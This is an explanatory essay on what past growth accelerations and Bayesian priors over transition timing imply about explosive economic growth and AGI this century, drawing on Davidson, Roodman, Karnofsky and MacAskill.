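# What past accelerations in economic growth say about explosive growth this century

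## The question, the growth record and the basic terms

Economic growth is the rise in an economy's output from one year to the next. For the whole world, economists measure it with gross world product (GWP), the world's total output in a year, adjusted for inflation. For most of the past 12,000 years, GWP grew too slowly for people at the time to notice. Growth sped up around the spread of farming and again, much more visibly, around the Industrial Revolution. Since about 1900 it has been roughly 3% a year. Researchers disagree about whether growth will speed up again and how much the earlier accelerations can help forecast this.

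Part of the dispute comes from two trends that point in different directions. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, compares them. The first is frontier growth, the growth of output per person in the most technologically advanced economies. In the United States, which is usually used to represent the frontier, output per person has risen by about 1.8% a year since 1870, with the Great Depression as the only large interruption. People became about fourteen times richer over that period, while the growth rate hardly changed.

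The other trend is that of GWP over 10,000 years, during which growth has sped up. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, assembled a GWP series from 10,000 BCE to 2019. By Davidson's reading, annual growth in that series first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. Forecasters who extend the frontier trend expect output per person to grow at 2% a year until 2100, while those who extend the GWP trend expect GWP to be growing at 30% a year within a few decades.

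The trends are compatible as descriptions of the past. GWP is population multiplied by average income, so its growth includes population growth and catch-up by poorer countries, neither of which shows up in American output per person. The trends conflict only as forecasts, because GWP cannot keep accelerating for long unless the frontier accelerates too. Davidson gives more weight to the steady trend for the near future, because its data are recent and better, and increasing weight to the long series for more distant forecasts. Economists have proposed explanations for the recent steadiness, most notably falling birth rates, but there is no general agreement on any of them.

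### From 3% to 30%

Davidson defines explosive growth as GWP growth above 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. Because growth compounds, ten years at 30% would make the world economy almost 14 times as large, whereas ten years at 3% would make it only 34% larger. At 3%, a 14-fold rise would take about 89 years. GWP now doubles about every 23 years, but at 30% growth it would double in a little over two and a half years.

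Davidson's shorter companion piece, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), illustrates this with familiar changes. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to bring electricity into factories and homes. At ten times the speed, they would have needed seven years. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983, for about $10,000, and by 2021 some 3.5 billion people used smartphones. At ten times the speed, that change would have taken about four years. Explosive growth in this sense refers only to speed, and Davidson adds that it need not be good for anyone.

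Other writers define explosive growth slightly differently. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, consider a roughly tenfold acceleration, comparable to the effect of the Industrial Revolution. Their research institute, Epoch AI, summarizes that work in *Explosive Growth from AI*, which measures the acceleration from the growth rates common in today's frontier economies. Ten times those rates would be somewhat below 30% wherever frontier economies grow more slowly than the world does. Both works, like Davidson's, treat AI that can do most human jobs as the most likely cause of such growth.

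A growth transition, a broader idea than explosive growth, is a large and lasting rise in the growth rate of the world economy. A single year above 30% would not count, nor would a quick rebound after a war. The term has no fixed threshold for "large", so every calculation that uses it has to state one, and the choice matters a good deal. A lasting rise from 3% to 6% would cut the economy's doubling time to 12 years and transform economic life, but it would fall far short of explosive growth.

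### The record in outline

Roodman's series starts with 4 million people living on about $400 a year each in 1990 dollars, for a GWP of $1.6 billion. It ends at about $74 trillion in 2019, a 46,000-fold increase, or fifteen and a half doublings. GWP stood at $741 billion in 1820, so the world economy went through about nine doublings in nearly 12,000 years and then almost seven more in the next two centuries.

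Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so, as Roodman notes, the early history of GWP is mostly the history of population. The economist Michael Kremer published a widely used set of population estimates in 1993, and Equitable Growth reproduces the main figures. The growth rates in the last column are calculated from these figures.

| Date | World population | Average growth a year since the previous date |
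|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 million | |
| 1000 BCE | 50 million | 0.03% |
| 1 CE | 170 million | 0.12% |
| 1000 | 265 million | 0.04% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.09% |
| 1750 | 720 million | 0.21% |
| 1850 | 1.2 billion | 0.51% |
| 1900 | 1.8 billion | 0.81% |
| 1950 | 2.5 billion | 0.66% |
| about 2000 | 6 billion | 1.75% |

Growth rises over the table as a whole, but not at every step. It fell by about two thirds in the first millennium CE and dipped again in the first half of the twentieth century. The older estimates are also rough. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces several of the standard series to the same few sources, and Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) refers to "significant ignorance" about growth rates before modern times.

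Two rival kinds of model describe this record. In an episodic model, the growth rate is roughly steady within each era and jumps between eras. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits three such eras, labelled hunting, farming and industry, to two million years of estimates, and finds that growth became more than a hundred times faster from each era to the next.

In a hyperbolic model, the growth rate rises continuously with the level of output, so there are no separate eras. If Y is output and s a constant, the growth rate equals s × Y^B, where the exponent B is called the scale effect. With B = 0, growth is exponential, with the same rate at every level of output. With B = 0.5, a fourfold rise in output doubles the growth rate, and each doubling of output takes only about 71% as long as the last. Durations that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite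 total, so if the first doubling takes 100 years, infinitely many fit into about 341 years. A hyperbolic curve projected forward therefore reaches infinite output at a definite date. No real economy could do that, so the model must fail before then, though it may hold for a long while first. On Roodman's plot of such a curve, farming and industry appear as "gentle ripples on a long-term climb".

### Prior, likelihood ratio and posterior

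Bayes' rule is the standard way for a forecaster to learn from so short a list of events. Suppose, for example, that a lift in good condition breaks down on one day in 100 and a faulty one on one day in 10, each day independently of the others. A new tenant, judging by other buildings, thinks there is a 10% chance that the lift in this building is faulty. That starting probability is called the prior.

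On the first day the lift breaks down. A breakdown on any given day is ten times as probable with a faulty lift as with a sound one. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed data are under one hypothesis than under another, is therefore ten. Under Bayes' rule, the tenant multiplies the odds by this ratio. Odds of 1 to 9 become 10 to 9, or about 53%, and this new probability is called the posterior. If the lift fails again on the second day, the odds rise to 100 to 9, or 92%. A day without a breakdown has a probability of 0.90 if the lift is faulty and 0.99 if it is sound, so it shifts the odds only slightly, but twenty such days in a row lower the probability of a faulty lift from 92% to 62%.

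Another tenant knows that an engineer has just overhauled the lift, and so starts at one chance in 10,000 that it is faulty. After the same two breakdowns, this tenant puts the chance at 1% rather than 92%, and the difference comes entirely from the prior.

A prior is weak when it spreads probability so widely over the possible rates or timings that a few observations can change it a lot. For example, a third tenant who knows nothing about lifts might give equal chances of 25% to breakdown rates of one day in 10, in 100, in 1,000 and in 10,000. If the lift breaks down on the first day, the probability of the highest rate rises from 25% to 90%. The tenant still thinks a breakdown on any given day is unlikely. Averaged over the four rates, the chance was under 3% before the first day, and although it more than triples after the breakdown, it is still only 9% for the next day.

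A forecaster with a weak prior about growth transitions declines to rule out high transition rates in advance, but does not claim that a transition is probable. Davidson distinguishes three attitudes to explosive growth: confidence that it will happen, confidence that it will not, and ignorance about whether it will. A weak prior fits the third. To turn that ignorance into a number, the forecaster still has to choose which rates to consider and how much probability to give each, and two people who both profess to know nothing can choose differently.

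### Whether, when and how large

Arguments about the growth record often conflate three questions that need separate answers: whether growth will ever jump again, whether it will do so within the next century, and whether the jump will be large enough to count as explosive. Hanson first asks whether a faster growth mode is possible at all, then estimates how soon it might arrive and how fast it might be.

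The growth record is most relevant to whether explosive growth could ever happen. Many people find 30% growth implausible because no country has come near it. Davidson replies that the same reasoning would have wrongly ruled out 0.3% growth in 5000 BCE and 3% growth in 1750. This is a good reply to anyone who says explosive growth can never happen, though the economy may be nearing some fundamental limit and have no faster mode of growth left.

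Past accelerations are a weaker reply to doubts that explosive growth will happen this century. Growth has not risen tenfold within any hundred years since 5000 BCE, and even the rise from 0.3% to 3% took longer. Davidson concedes that a rise to 30% by 2100 would be quicker than any comparable one in history. He argues that the time growth takes to rise tenfold has shrunk from thousands of years to hundreds, so the length of the last rise is a poor guide to the next. That may be so, but two intervals are weak evidence of a trend.

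Forecasting the date of a transition also requires a clock, meaning the unit in which the forecaster counts the chances for one to occur. The obvious unit is the calendar year. Another is the doubling of output, which makes sense if a transition depends on what an economy has built and learned, however long that took. The choice greatly affects how much weight recent history gets. The period from 1820 to 2019 makes up less than 2% of the years in Roodman's series but 43% of its doublings. Two hundred years without a new transition after the Industrial Revolution would therefore be a much longer wait, relative to the whole series, when measured in doublings than in years.

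The size of the next jump in growth is a separate question from whether and when it happens. If it resembled the jumps in Hanson's reconstruction, the world economy would double in a matter of weeks, far beyond the 30% threshold, but if it only doubled the growth rate, growth would never reach that threshold. The probability of another transition therefore differs from the probability of explosive growth. To take invented figures, a forecaster might be 80% sure that growth will jump again some day, put the chance of a jump this century at 40%, and think that half of such jumps would be large enough. The probability of explosive growth this century would then be 20%, a quarter of the probability that growth ever jumps again.

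The remaining problem is the small sample. History offers two transitions, or three counting the first spread of human hunters, and a statistician would not normally draw a firm conclusion from so few cases. But the lift example shows that a few cases can still matter a great deal. Two events cannot establish the rate at which transitions occur, but they can make very low rates hard to believe for someone who began with no strong view, while barely affecting someone who began with good reason to think such events almost impossible. How far the growth record should move a forecaster therefore depends on how weak a prior it is reasonable to start from, and on what that prior spreads its probability over.

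## Weak priors over the timing of a transition, and what two observations do to them

The simplest way to turn the growth record into a forecast is to treat growth transitions as random events that follow a Poisson process. This model assumes that transitions have a constant underlying rate, and that the time since the last one doesn't affect the chance of another. Economic history probably violates both assumptions, but they are a reasonable starting point for someone who claims to know very little. The rate is unknown, but the number of transitions in a known period is evidence about it.

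For this calculation, a transition is a lasting rise of at least tenfold in the average growth rate of GWP. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) includes a series with two such rises. Its figures imply that growth averaged about 0.001% a year between 25,000 and 10,000 BCE, 0.08% between 5000 BCE and 1700, and 2.3% between 1820 and 2019.

### From a prior to a probability

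The unknown rate λ (lambda) is the average number of transitions per unit of time. If a forecaster knew λ, the chance of no transition in the next t units of time would be e^(−λt). With one transition every 5,000 years on average, the chance of a century without one would be 98%.

A forecaster who does not know λ needs a prior over its possible values. The usual choice is a gamma distribution, whose density at λ is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). Using this prior is roughly equivalent to having already seen a transitions in b units of time. The weakest priors set b to zero, which leaves only λ^(a−1).

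Suppose n transitions then occur in T units of time. For a given λ, the probability of this is proportional to λ^n × e^(−λT). By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior by this likelihood gives a posterior proportional to λ^(n+a−1) × e^(−λT). This is another gamma curve, with mean (n+a)/T.

To forecast the next t units, the forecaster averages e^(−λt) over the posterior. This means dividing the integral of λ^(n+a−1) × e^(−λ(T+t)) by the integral of λ^(n+a−1) × e^(−λT). Each integral equals the same constant divided by a power of the time in its exponent, so the constants cancel and the chance of no transition is (T/(T+t))^(n+a). The chance of at least one is therefore:

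1 − (T/(T+t))^(n+a)

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, derive this formula for a = 0 and a = 1. It adapts a much older rule, which Laplace used to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the last N days. His answer was (N+1)/(N+2), so three sunrises would justify 80% confidence in a fourth. The rule assumes that all values of the unknown daily chance were equally likely beforehand, as Understanding Uncertainty's *Laplace's law of succession* explains. In general, after S successes in T trials, the chance of success on the next trial is (S+1)/(T+2), as if the forecaster had seen one extra success and one extra failure.

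Laplace's rule needs separate trials, which sunrises provide but growth transitions do not. Sevilla and Erdil illustrate the problem with two seismologists who have seen a decade pass without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also be quiet. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 50%, which is what the formula above gives for n = 0, a = 1 and equal periods. Laplace's rule with infinitely short trials is thus the gamma formula with one virtual event.

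### Three weak priors

The constant a fixes how much the forecaster favours high rates before looking at any history. With a = 1, every rate has equal weight, so a rate between one and two transitions per thousand years is as probable as a rate between 101 and 102. Each tenfold range of rates therefore gets ten times the probability of the range below it, so the forecaster starts out heavily favouring frequent transitions. Sevilla and Erdil still recommend a virtual event as a general rule, because it gives a sensible answer even when nothing has happened yet. They warn that it makes low rates artificially unlikely, so it works badly when there was good reason to expect a long wait.

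With a = 0, every tenfold range of rates gets the same probability. For example, a rate between once in 1,000 years and once in 10,000 years is as probable as one between once in 10,000 years and once in 100,000 years. This is the only prior that stays the same when the forecaster switches from years to days or centuries, so it is a natural choice for someone who knows nothing about the timescale. It fails if no event has occurred, because the exponent is then zero and the formula gives a transition zero probability however long the wait.

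The value a = 1/2 comes from the British statistician Harold Jeffreys, who wanted a method whose result would not depend on how the forecaster describes the unknown quantity. Someone who considers all rates equally probable cannot also consider all average waiting times equally probable, even though a rate determines the average waiting time. The LessWrong discussion of *Rethinking Laplace's rule of succession* raises this problem for Laplace's rule, which treats all probabilities as equally likely and so cannot treat all odds as equally likely. Jeffreys' method gives matching priors under either description. For the rate of a Poisson process, the prior is proportional to λ^(−1/2), which gives each tenfold range of rates about three times the probability of the range below.

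None of these three curves is strictly a probability distribution, because the area under each is infinite. Updating on two observed transitions is enough to give an ordinary posterior distribution in all three cases.

### Two transitions, in years and in doublings

In calendar time, the record has two transitions in about 12,000 years, and the forecast covers the next 100. T/(T+t) is therefore 12,000/12,100, or about 0.9917. Under Jeffreys' prior, the probability of no transition in the next 100 years is this ratio raised to the power 2.5, which leaves a 2.1% chance of another transition. The other two priors give 1.6% and 2.5%.

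When time is measured in doublings of output, T is 15.5, the number of doublings in Roodman's series since 10,000 BCE, and t is 4.3, the number that another century of 3% growth would add. Jeffreys' prior then gives a 46% chance of another transition within those 4.3 doublings, or 45% with the counts rounded down to 15 and 4.

| Prior | Next 100 years, counted in years | Next 100 years, counted in doublings |
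|---|---|---|
| a = 0 (equal weight to each tenfold range) | 1.6% | 39% |
| a = 1/2 (Jeffreys) | 2.1% | 46% |
| a = 1 (equal weight to each rate) | 2.5% | 52% |

Measuring time in doublings instead of years changes the answer by a factor of more than 20, because the coming century is less than 1% as long as the record in years but 28% as long in doublings. The choice of prior, which takes up most of the statistical literature on such problems, changes the answer by a factor of about one and a half at most.

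The doubling figure also has a weakness, since it depends on how fast the economy grows before a transition. Roodman thinks it is reasonable, on conventional grounds, to expect growth to slow eventually to 2.5% a year or less. At 2%, the economy would double only 2.9 times in the next century, and the chance of a transition under Jeffreys' prior would drop to 35%.

On either clock, the formula also implies that another transition will come eventually, because the chance approaches 100% as t grows. A finite version of Laplace's rule has a similar consequence, which the philosopher C. D. Broad pointed out and Zabell (1989) discusses. If the first m balls drawn from an urn of n balls are all black, the chance that every ball in the urn is black is (m+1)/(n+1), which is small unless m is a large share of n. By the same logic, no finite record of steady growth could make it probable that growth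 will stay steady forever. A forecaster who thinks the economy may have no faster mode left has to add that possibility separately. Giving it a 20% chance would cut the 46% to 37%.

### The case for counting in doublings

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues for the doubling clock. In *Hyperbolic growth*, he uses the economist Brad DeLong's estimates to list how long each doubling of world output took. The first doubling of the Common Era took 1,000 years. The next seven took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, ending in 1975, and the one after that took 20.

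Christiano claims that the wait for a significant acceleration tends to be a small multiple of the current doubling time. In the year 1000, when output took centuries to double, an acceleration within one lifetime was very unlikely. An economy that doubles every 23 years doubles about as many times in a century as the world economy did between the birth of Christ and 1860. If accelerations occur at random, at a rate set by current growth, each doubling should carry a substantial chance of one. He concludes only that forecasters should take the possibility seriously, not that an acceleration is imminent, and he accepts that decades of slower growth make stagnation more likely.

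This fits the idea that transitions depend on what an economy has built and learned. Hanson also measures his growth eras in doublings. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* quotes his remark that no era has yet lasted twenty doublings.

But some of the forces that hold growth back, such as pandemics and human rulers, run on calendar time. Davidson thinks that calendar time and growth in output both matter in judging how long a slowdown has lasted. By his reckoning, growth has been slower since 1970 than before, and output rose 5.4-fold over those 50 years. An earlier slowdown, from 200 BCE to 1000 CE, lasted 1,200 years, but output rose only 1.7-fold. The recent slowdown is therefore much shorter in years but much longer in doublings of output, so either measure alone would be misleading.

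### Using the same data twice

A more basic worry is that people proposed the doubling clock after seeing that accelerations had come closer together over time. The clock speeds up as the economy grows, so shrinking gaps become roughly even when measured on it. A forecaster who adopts the clock because it evens out the gaps, and then takes the even gaps as evidence of a constant rate, has counted the same observations twice.

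One remedy is to treat the clocks as rival hypotheses and calculate how probable the actual dates are under each. Roodman also gives rough figures back to 1 million BCE, which add five doublings to the record. If transitions came at random in calendar time over those million years, the chance that both would fall in the last 12,000 years would be about 1 in 7,000. Those 12,000 years contain 15.5 of the 20.5 doublings, so the chance is 57% on the doubling clock. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 4,000 in favour of the doubling clock.

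The evidence for doublings is less decisive than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from prehistory. The early population figures are little better than guesses, and Roodman notes that natural language may have developed only 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. An economic transition may have been impossible before people could pass on ideas in speech, in which case the earlier millennia without one should not count against calendar time. If we start counting 50,000 years ago, the likelihood ratio falls from 4,000 to about 16. That still favours doublings, but not by enough to sway someone with firm reasons for preferring calendar time.

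The dates also fit other clocks that speed up over time, such as one that counts years of human life. As Roodman recounts, the economist Simon Kuznets argued in 1960 that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries can benefit everyone. Interpolating between Roodman's population estimates gives about 1.3 trillion years of human life since 10,000 BCE, and about 0.9 trillion in the 990,000 years before that. On this clock, the chance that both transitions would fall in the last 12,000 years is 36%, and two events are too few to distinguish that from 57%. But a population of eight billion would add another 0.8 trillion years of life in the coming century, which with Jeffreys' prior makes the chance of a transition about 70%. The evidence against the calendar clock therefore does not show that the doubling clock, with its 46%, is the right one.

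A fairer test uses only what happened after the pattern of shrinking gaps was already visible. By 1820, GWP had doubled almost nine times and both transitions had begun. With Jeffreys' prior, a forecaster in that year would have put the chance of a third transition within the next 6.6 doublings at 75% on the doubling clock and, for the same period, at 4% on the calendar clock. Those doublings took until 2019 without a third transition, which favours the calendar clock by a ratio of nearly four. Counting years of human life does about as badly as counting doublings. The test is somewhat harsh, since growth kept rising into the twentieth century and part of the wait was the Industrial Revolution still under way.

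Together, the tests make a pure calendar clock hard to defend over the very long run, but the last two centuries fit the doubling clock less well than its advocates would have predicted. Quoting either the 2% or the 46% on its own would be a mistake.

### Which transitions to count

The 12,000-year window starts close to the beginnings of farming. If the forecaster chose the date for that reason, the window was certain to include the farming transition whatever the true rate, so the transition is not evidence about the rate. Sevilla and Erdil therefore leave out any event used to set the start of the window. Their example is earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile, which struck in 2010, 2014 and 2015. Writing in 2022, they start at the 2010 earthquake, count the other two in 12 years, and with a = 0 find a 62% chance of another before 2030.

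Whether this rule applies to farming is debatable. Roodman has figures from before 10,000 BCE and mildly prefers to drop them, partly because of the break that language introduced, which has nothing to do with farming. A forecaster who uses his series can reasonably count both transitions, but one who starts the clock "when agriculture began" should count only the Industrial Revolution. With that single event, Jeffreys' prior gives a 1.2% chance of a transition in the next century if the clock is measured in years and 31% if it is measured in doublings. The choice of prior also matters more with a single event, and the three weak priors give chances from 22% to 39% on the doubling clock.

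Where no starting date stands out, Davidson's *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends trying several plausible ones and averaging the answers. In calendar time, the result can depend almost entirely on which dates are included. Moving the start back to 1 million BCE cuts the calendar figure about eightyfold, to 0.025%. The doubling figure only falls from 46% to 38%, because so little growth took place in the added years. This stability is an advantage of the doubling clock.

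The number of transitions is also open to dispute. Roodman writes that growth has accelerated markedly "at least twice" in the last 10,000 years. He also describes a law of acceleration that François Meyer proposed in 1947, based on upswings in 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 and 1750. One could also count the dates when, in Davidson's reading, growth first passed 0.03%, 0.3% and 3%. The table shows the chance of at least one more such event in the next century under Jeffreys' prior.

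| Events counted | In years | In doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Industry only, since 10,000 BCE | 1.2% | 31% |
| Farming and industry, since 10,000 BCE | 2.1% | 46% |
| Growth passing 0.03%, 0.3% and 3% | 2.9% | 58% |
| Meyer's four upswings | 3.7% | 67% |
| Farming and industry, since 1 million BCE | 0.025% | 38% |

The higher figures are partly forecasts of different events. Meyer's upswings have no stated size, and at least some would fail the tenfold test, so the 67% refers to a much milder event than a new Industrial Revolution. The thresholds are useful because the next one in the sequence, 30%, marks explosive growth. But they are arbitrary, and growth can first pass each of them only once, which fits poorly with the idea of events that happen at random. None of these recounts brings the calendar figure close to the doubling figure.

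### Events that have never happened

Unlike growth transitions, some events have no precedent, so n is zero and the estimate depends mostly on the prior. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* develops a method for one such event, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost.

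Davidson begins with Laplace's rule. AI research is usually dated to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, so by 2020 the field had gone 64 years without producing AGI. Laplace's rule then gives AGI a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in the next year and about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. But the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly. Davidson points out that this initial overoptimism also makes the later forecasts too high.

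His replacement still assumes repeated trials with a constant but unknown chance of success, and requires the forecaster to supply more of the prior. The main input is the first-trial probability, the chance that the first trial succeeds. The number of virtual successes determines how quickly repeated failure lowers the estimated chance of success. With a first-trial probability of 1/N and v virtual successes, the estimated chance on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). The forecaster also has to decide when the trials began and what counts as a trial.

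Davidson chooses the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with broader classes of events, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He calls the result "semi-informative" because it uses this general knowledge but ignores evidence about how close researchers are to the goal. For trials of one calendar year, he favours values between 1/1,000 and 1/100. A value of 1/300 with one virtual success implies a 50% chance of AGI within the first 299 years. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1 in 364, and the chance by the end of 2036 is about 4%, a fifth of what Laplace's rule gives.

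This method also depends on the choice of clock. Davidson also defines trials by the total years researchers have spent on AI, or by the computation used to develop the largest AI systems. In both cases a trial is a fixed percentage increase, because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort that AGI will take. These clocks therefore resemble the doubling clock for GWP. Both inputs were growing fast, so many trials would fit into a few years, and the central estimate for AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8% with researcher-years and to 15% with computation. His overall average, which reserves an initial 10% for AGI being impossible, is about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that he considers plausible give 1% to 18% by 2036.

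For AGI, the choice of clock changes the central forecast by a factor of up to four, but the first-trial probability matters more. Raising that probability from 1/1,000 to 1/100 raises the calendar forecast from 1% to 9%. For growth transitions, the clock matters far more than the prior, partly because the two observed transitions limit the plausible rates on any given clock. For an event that has never happened, such as AGI, only judgement rules out high rates at the start.

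The same idea applies to growth transitions if the forecaster restores b, the virtual period of observation. The chance of a transition becomes 1 − ((T+b)/(T+b+t))^(n+a). Suppose the forecaster's prior is equivalent to having seen about one transition in 10,000 years, so that a = 1 and b = 10,000. The chance of a transition in a given century is 1% before accounting for the two observed transitions, to farming and to industry, and 1.4% after. If the prior is instead equivalent to one transition in a million years, the chance rises from 0.01% to only 0.03%.

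## Reasons for starting with a strong prior against a transition this century

A weak prior suits a forecaster who has little idea how often growth transitions occur. Many people believe they know enough to say that a transition this century is very unlikely. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, writes in *Forecasting transformative AI* that people who find a claim too wild to believe, but cannot fault the argument for it, usually have a simple comparison in mind. Someone who hears that a start-up will be the next Google, for example, thinks of all the start-ups that were not. That comparison provides a prior, and the founder has to show why this company is different.

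Sceptics can compare a growth transition with the recent past or with the highest growth rates on record, or they can compare this century with all the others that civilization might last.

### The recent past

Growth in the richest countries has been steady for about 150 years, and patterns that have lasted so long usually continue. Explosive growth would break this pattern, so we should require strong evidence before considering it probable. Karnofsky adds that if an explosion were near, growth ought to be speeding up already, and it was not when he wrote in 2021. He thinks this is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform the world by 2036.

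Economists mostly expect growth to continue as it has in the recent past. Davidson describes a survey in which every expert gave a 90% chance that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. Their mean estimate was 2.1%. Seventy years at 2% followed by ten at 30% would average 5.1%, so explosive growth in the last decade of the century alone could push the average above 5%. But the experts rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10. They were given growth figures only for 1900 to 2000, and were not asked about outcomes they thought less than 10% likely. They may simply have extended that century's steady growth, in which case their answers add little to the status-quo argument.

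The strength of this argument depends on whether we measure history in years or in doublings of the economy. Measured in years, the rule that growth in the next century will resemble growth in the last has failed badly only a handful of times in 12,000 years. But at 3% growth, the economy would double 4.3 times in the coming century, and Roodman's series contains only about three and a half periods with that many doublings, two of which included a transition. Someone who measures history in doublings therefore has much less reason to expect the status quo to continue. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky notes that the longer record weakens the status-quo argument whether growth accelerated continuously or jumped between eras, though somewhat less in the second case.

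A forecaster who uses 150 years of steady growth to set the prior cannot then use those years as further evidence, because that would count them twice.

### Growth of 30% a year is unprecedented

According to Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On*, world growth has generally ranged from slightly below zero to about 7% a year. Explosive growth would be more than four times the top of that range. Davidson lists a related objection, that no sector of the economy shows signs of explosive growth. Sceptics argue that an outcome this far outside a long record must have a tiny probability.

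That follows only if whatever produced past growth rates will also produce future ones, and a transition is a change in what produces growth. A rise from 3% to 30% is also only a tenfold increase, whereas growth became about 80 times faster with farming and nearly 30 times faster with industry, based on the averages in Roodman's series.

Multiples are a better scale than percentage points for comparing growth transitions, and by that measure a rise to 30% growth is not unusually large. A sceptic could answer that percentage points matter more, since a rise of 27 points would be far larger than any before it. But percentage points understate the farming transition, which raised growth by less than a tenth of a point and yet cut the economy's doubling time from about 70,000 years to under 900.

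The objection about the speed of the change is harder to dismiss, because both earlier transitions took far longer than a century. A sceptic may also doubt that an economy could physically double its factories and power stations every two and a half years. But that doubt is about how growth works, so it needs evidence other than the observed range of growth rates.

### Few centuries can be exceptional

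Civilization might last for a very long time, and only a few of its centuries can be exceptional, so ours probably is not one of them. The philosopher William MacAskill develops this argument in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), though his subject is influence rather than growth transitions as such. He defines the most influential time as the one when a person trying to improve the very long-run future could do the most good with a given amount of resources. Some people think that time is now, often because they expect AI to determine the future within decades.

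MacAskill puts the prior chance that our century is the most influential at 1/n, where n is the number of centuries civilization lasts. His rough estimate is 1 in a million, or 1 in 100,000 if the most influential century must come in the first tenth of history. Raising a prior of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10,000. A randomized trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance gives a ratio of about 3.

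MacAskill also finds the conclusion "fishy". If someone deals a pack of cards in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, people who conclude they live at the most important moment in history should suspect an error in their reasoning, especially since people during the Reformation or the world wars could have thought the same. He suggests the evidence might justify a likelihood ratio of 100 at most, and puts his posterior between 0.1% and 1%, a range he calls "very made-up and very unstable".

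In the comments on the essay, the philosopher Toby Ord objects that its conclusion depends mostly on the uniform prior. Nobody knows how many centuries are to come, so he thinks the prior should shrink for more distant ones. Some pivotal events, such as human extinction, also prevent any later ones, which makes early dates more likely. Ord illustrates this with Laplace's rule. If no such event has happened in the roughly 2,000 centuries humans have existed, the chance of one in the next century is 1 in 2,002. He prefers to count lives rather than centuries, and about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive today, so the chance becomes about 5%. Jeffreys' prior would halve both figures.

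The table applies MacAskill's likelihood ratio of 100 to each of these priors.

| Prior | Starting chance for this century | After evidence with a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 1,000,000 centuries | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| Uniform over 100,000 centuries | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Laplace's rule, counting centuries | 0.05% | 4.8% |
| Laplace's rule, counting lives | 5% | 84% |

MacAskill replies that Laplace's rule gives absurd answers to similar questions. The first person would have to be 50% confident of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions of people would follow. If there were only three people, their chances of being the most influential would add up to three quarters, although one of them must be. Ord answers that he would use the rule only when the future population is unknown, or when an early event rules out later ones. He also objects that the uniform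 prior implies that extinction in the next century is almost impossible.

Ord acknowledges that his version also has a weakness. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without a pivotal event would have been only 1 in 2,001. In a revised paper, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), MacAskill calls Ord's proposal a "red herring". He agrees there are reasons to think earlier people are more influential, but he treats those reasons as evidence and keeps the prior uniform.

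Another commenter on the essay distinguishes the first year in which someone was named Steve from the year with the most Steves. It makes sense to expect the first to come early, but the second could come at almost any time. MacAskill's question is like asking for the year with the most Steves, since only one century can be the most influential. A growth transition is closer to the first Steve, because it need not be the biggest ever and does not prevent others. His very low prior therefore does not carry over to transitions in general, which have already happened twice in 120 centuries.

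### Growth cannot continue for 10,000 years

MacAskill's argument applies better to the claim that this century will be among the fastest-growing of all time. Karnofsky replies that it almost certainly will be, even without an explosion. In *This Can't Go On*, he supposes the world economy keeps growing at 2% a year, roughly the pace of frontier growth. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

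The figures hold up. Growth of 2% for 8,200 years multiplies output by 3.3 × 10^70. Karnofsky divides a high estimate of the galaxy's mass by the mass of hydrogen, the lightest atom, and gets 5.4 × 10^69 atoms. Even if that count were a thousand times too low, the economy would reach the limit only 350 years later. At 3% growth, the economy would reach 10^70 times its present size in about 5,450 years. MacAskill accepts a version of the argument in which 10,000 years of 2% growth would produce 10^19 present-day economies per atom. Using Karnofsky's count of atoms, the number should be about 10^16, which is equally implausible.

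Some readers objected that people could keep finding more valuable uses for the same atoms. Karnofsky responds in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* with a deliberately extreme example. He imagines one person for every atom in the galaxy, each enjoying a year of bliss in which every second is worth as much as the world's annual output. With 2% growth, the economy would be worth more than all of this after about 9,000 years. (He says 9,150 because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) He concedes that this does not prove such growth impossible, but asks why anyone would expect a trend a few hundred years old to last that long.

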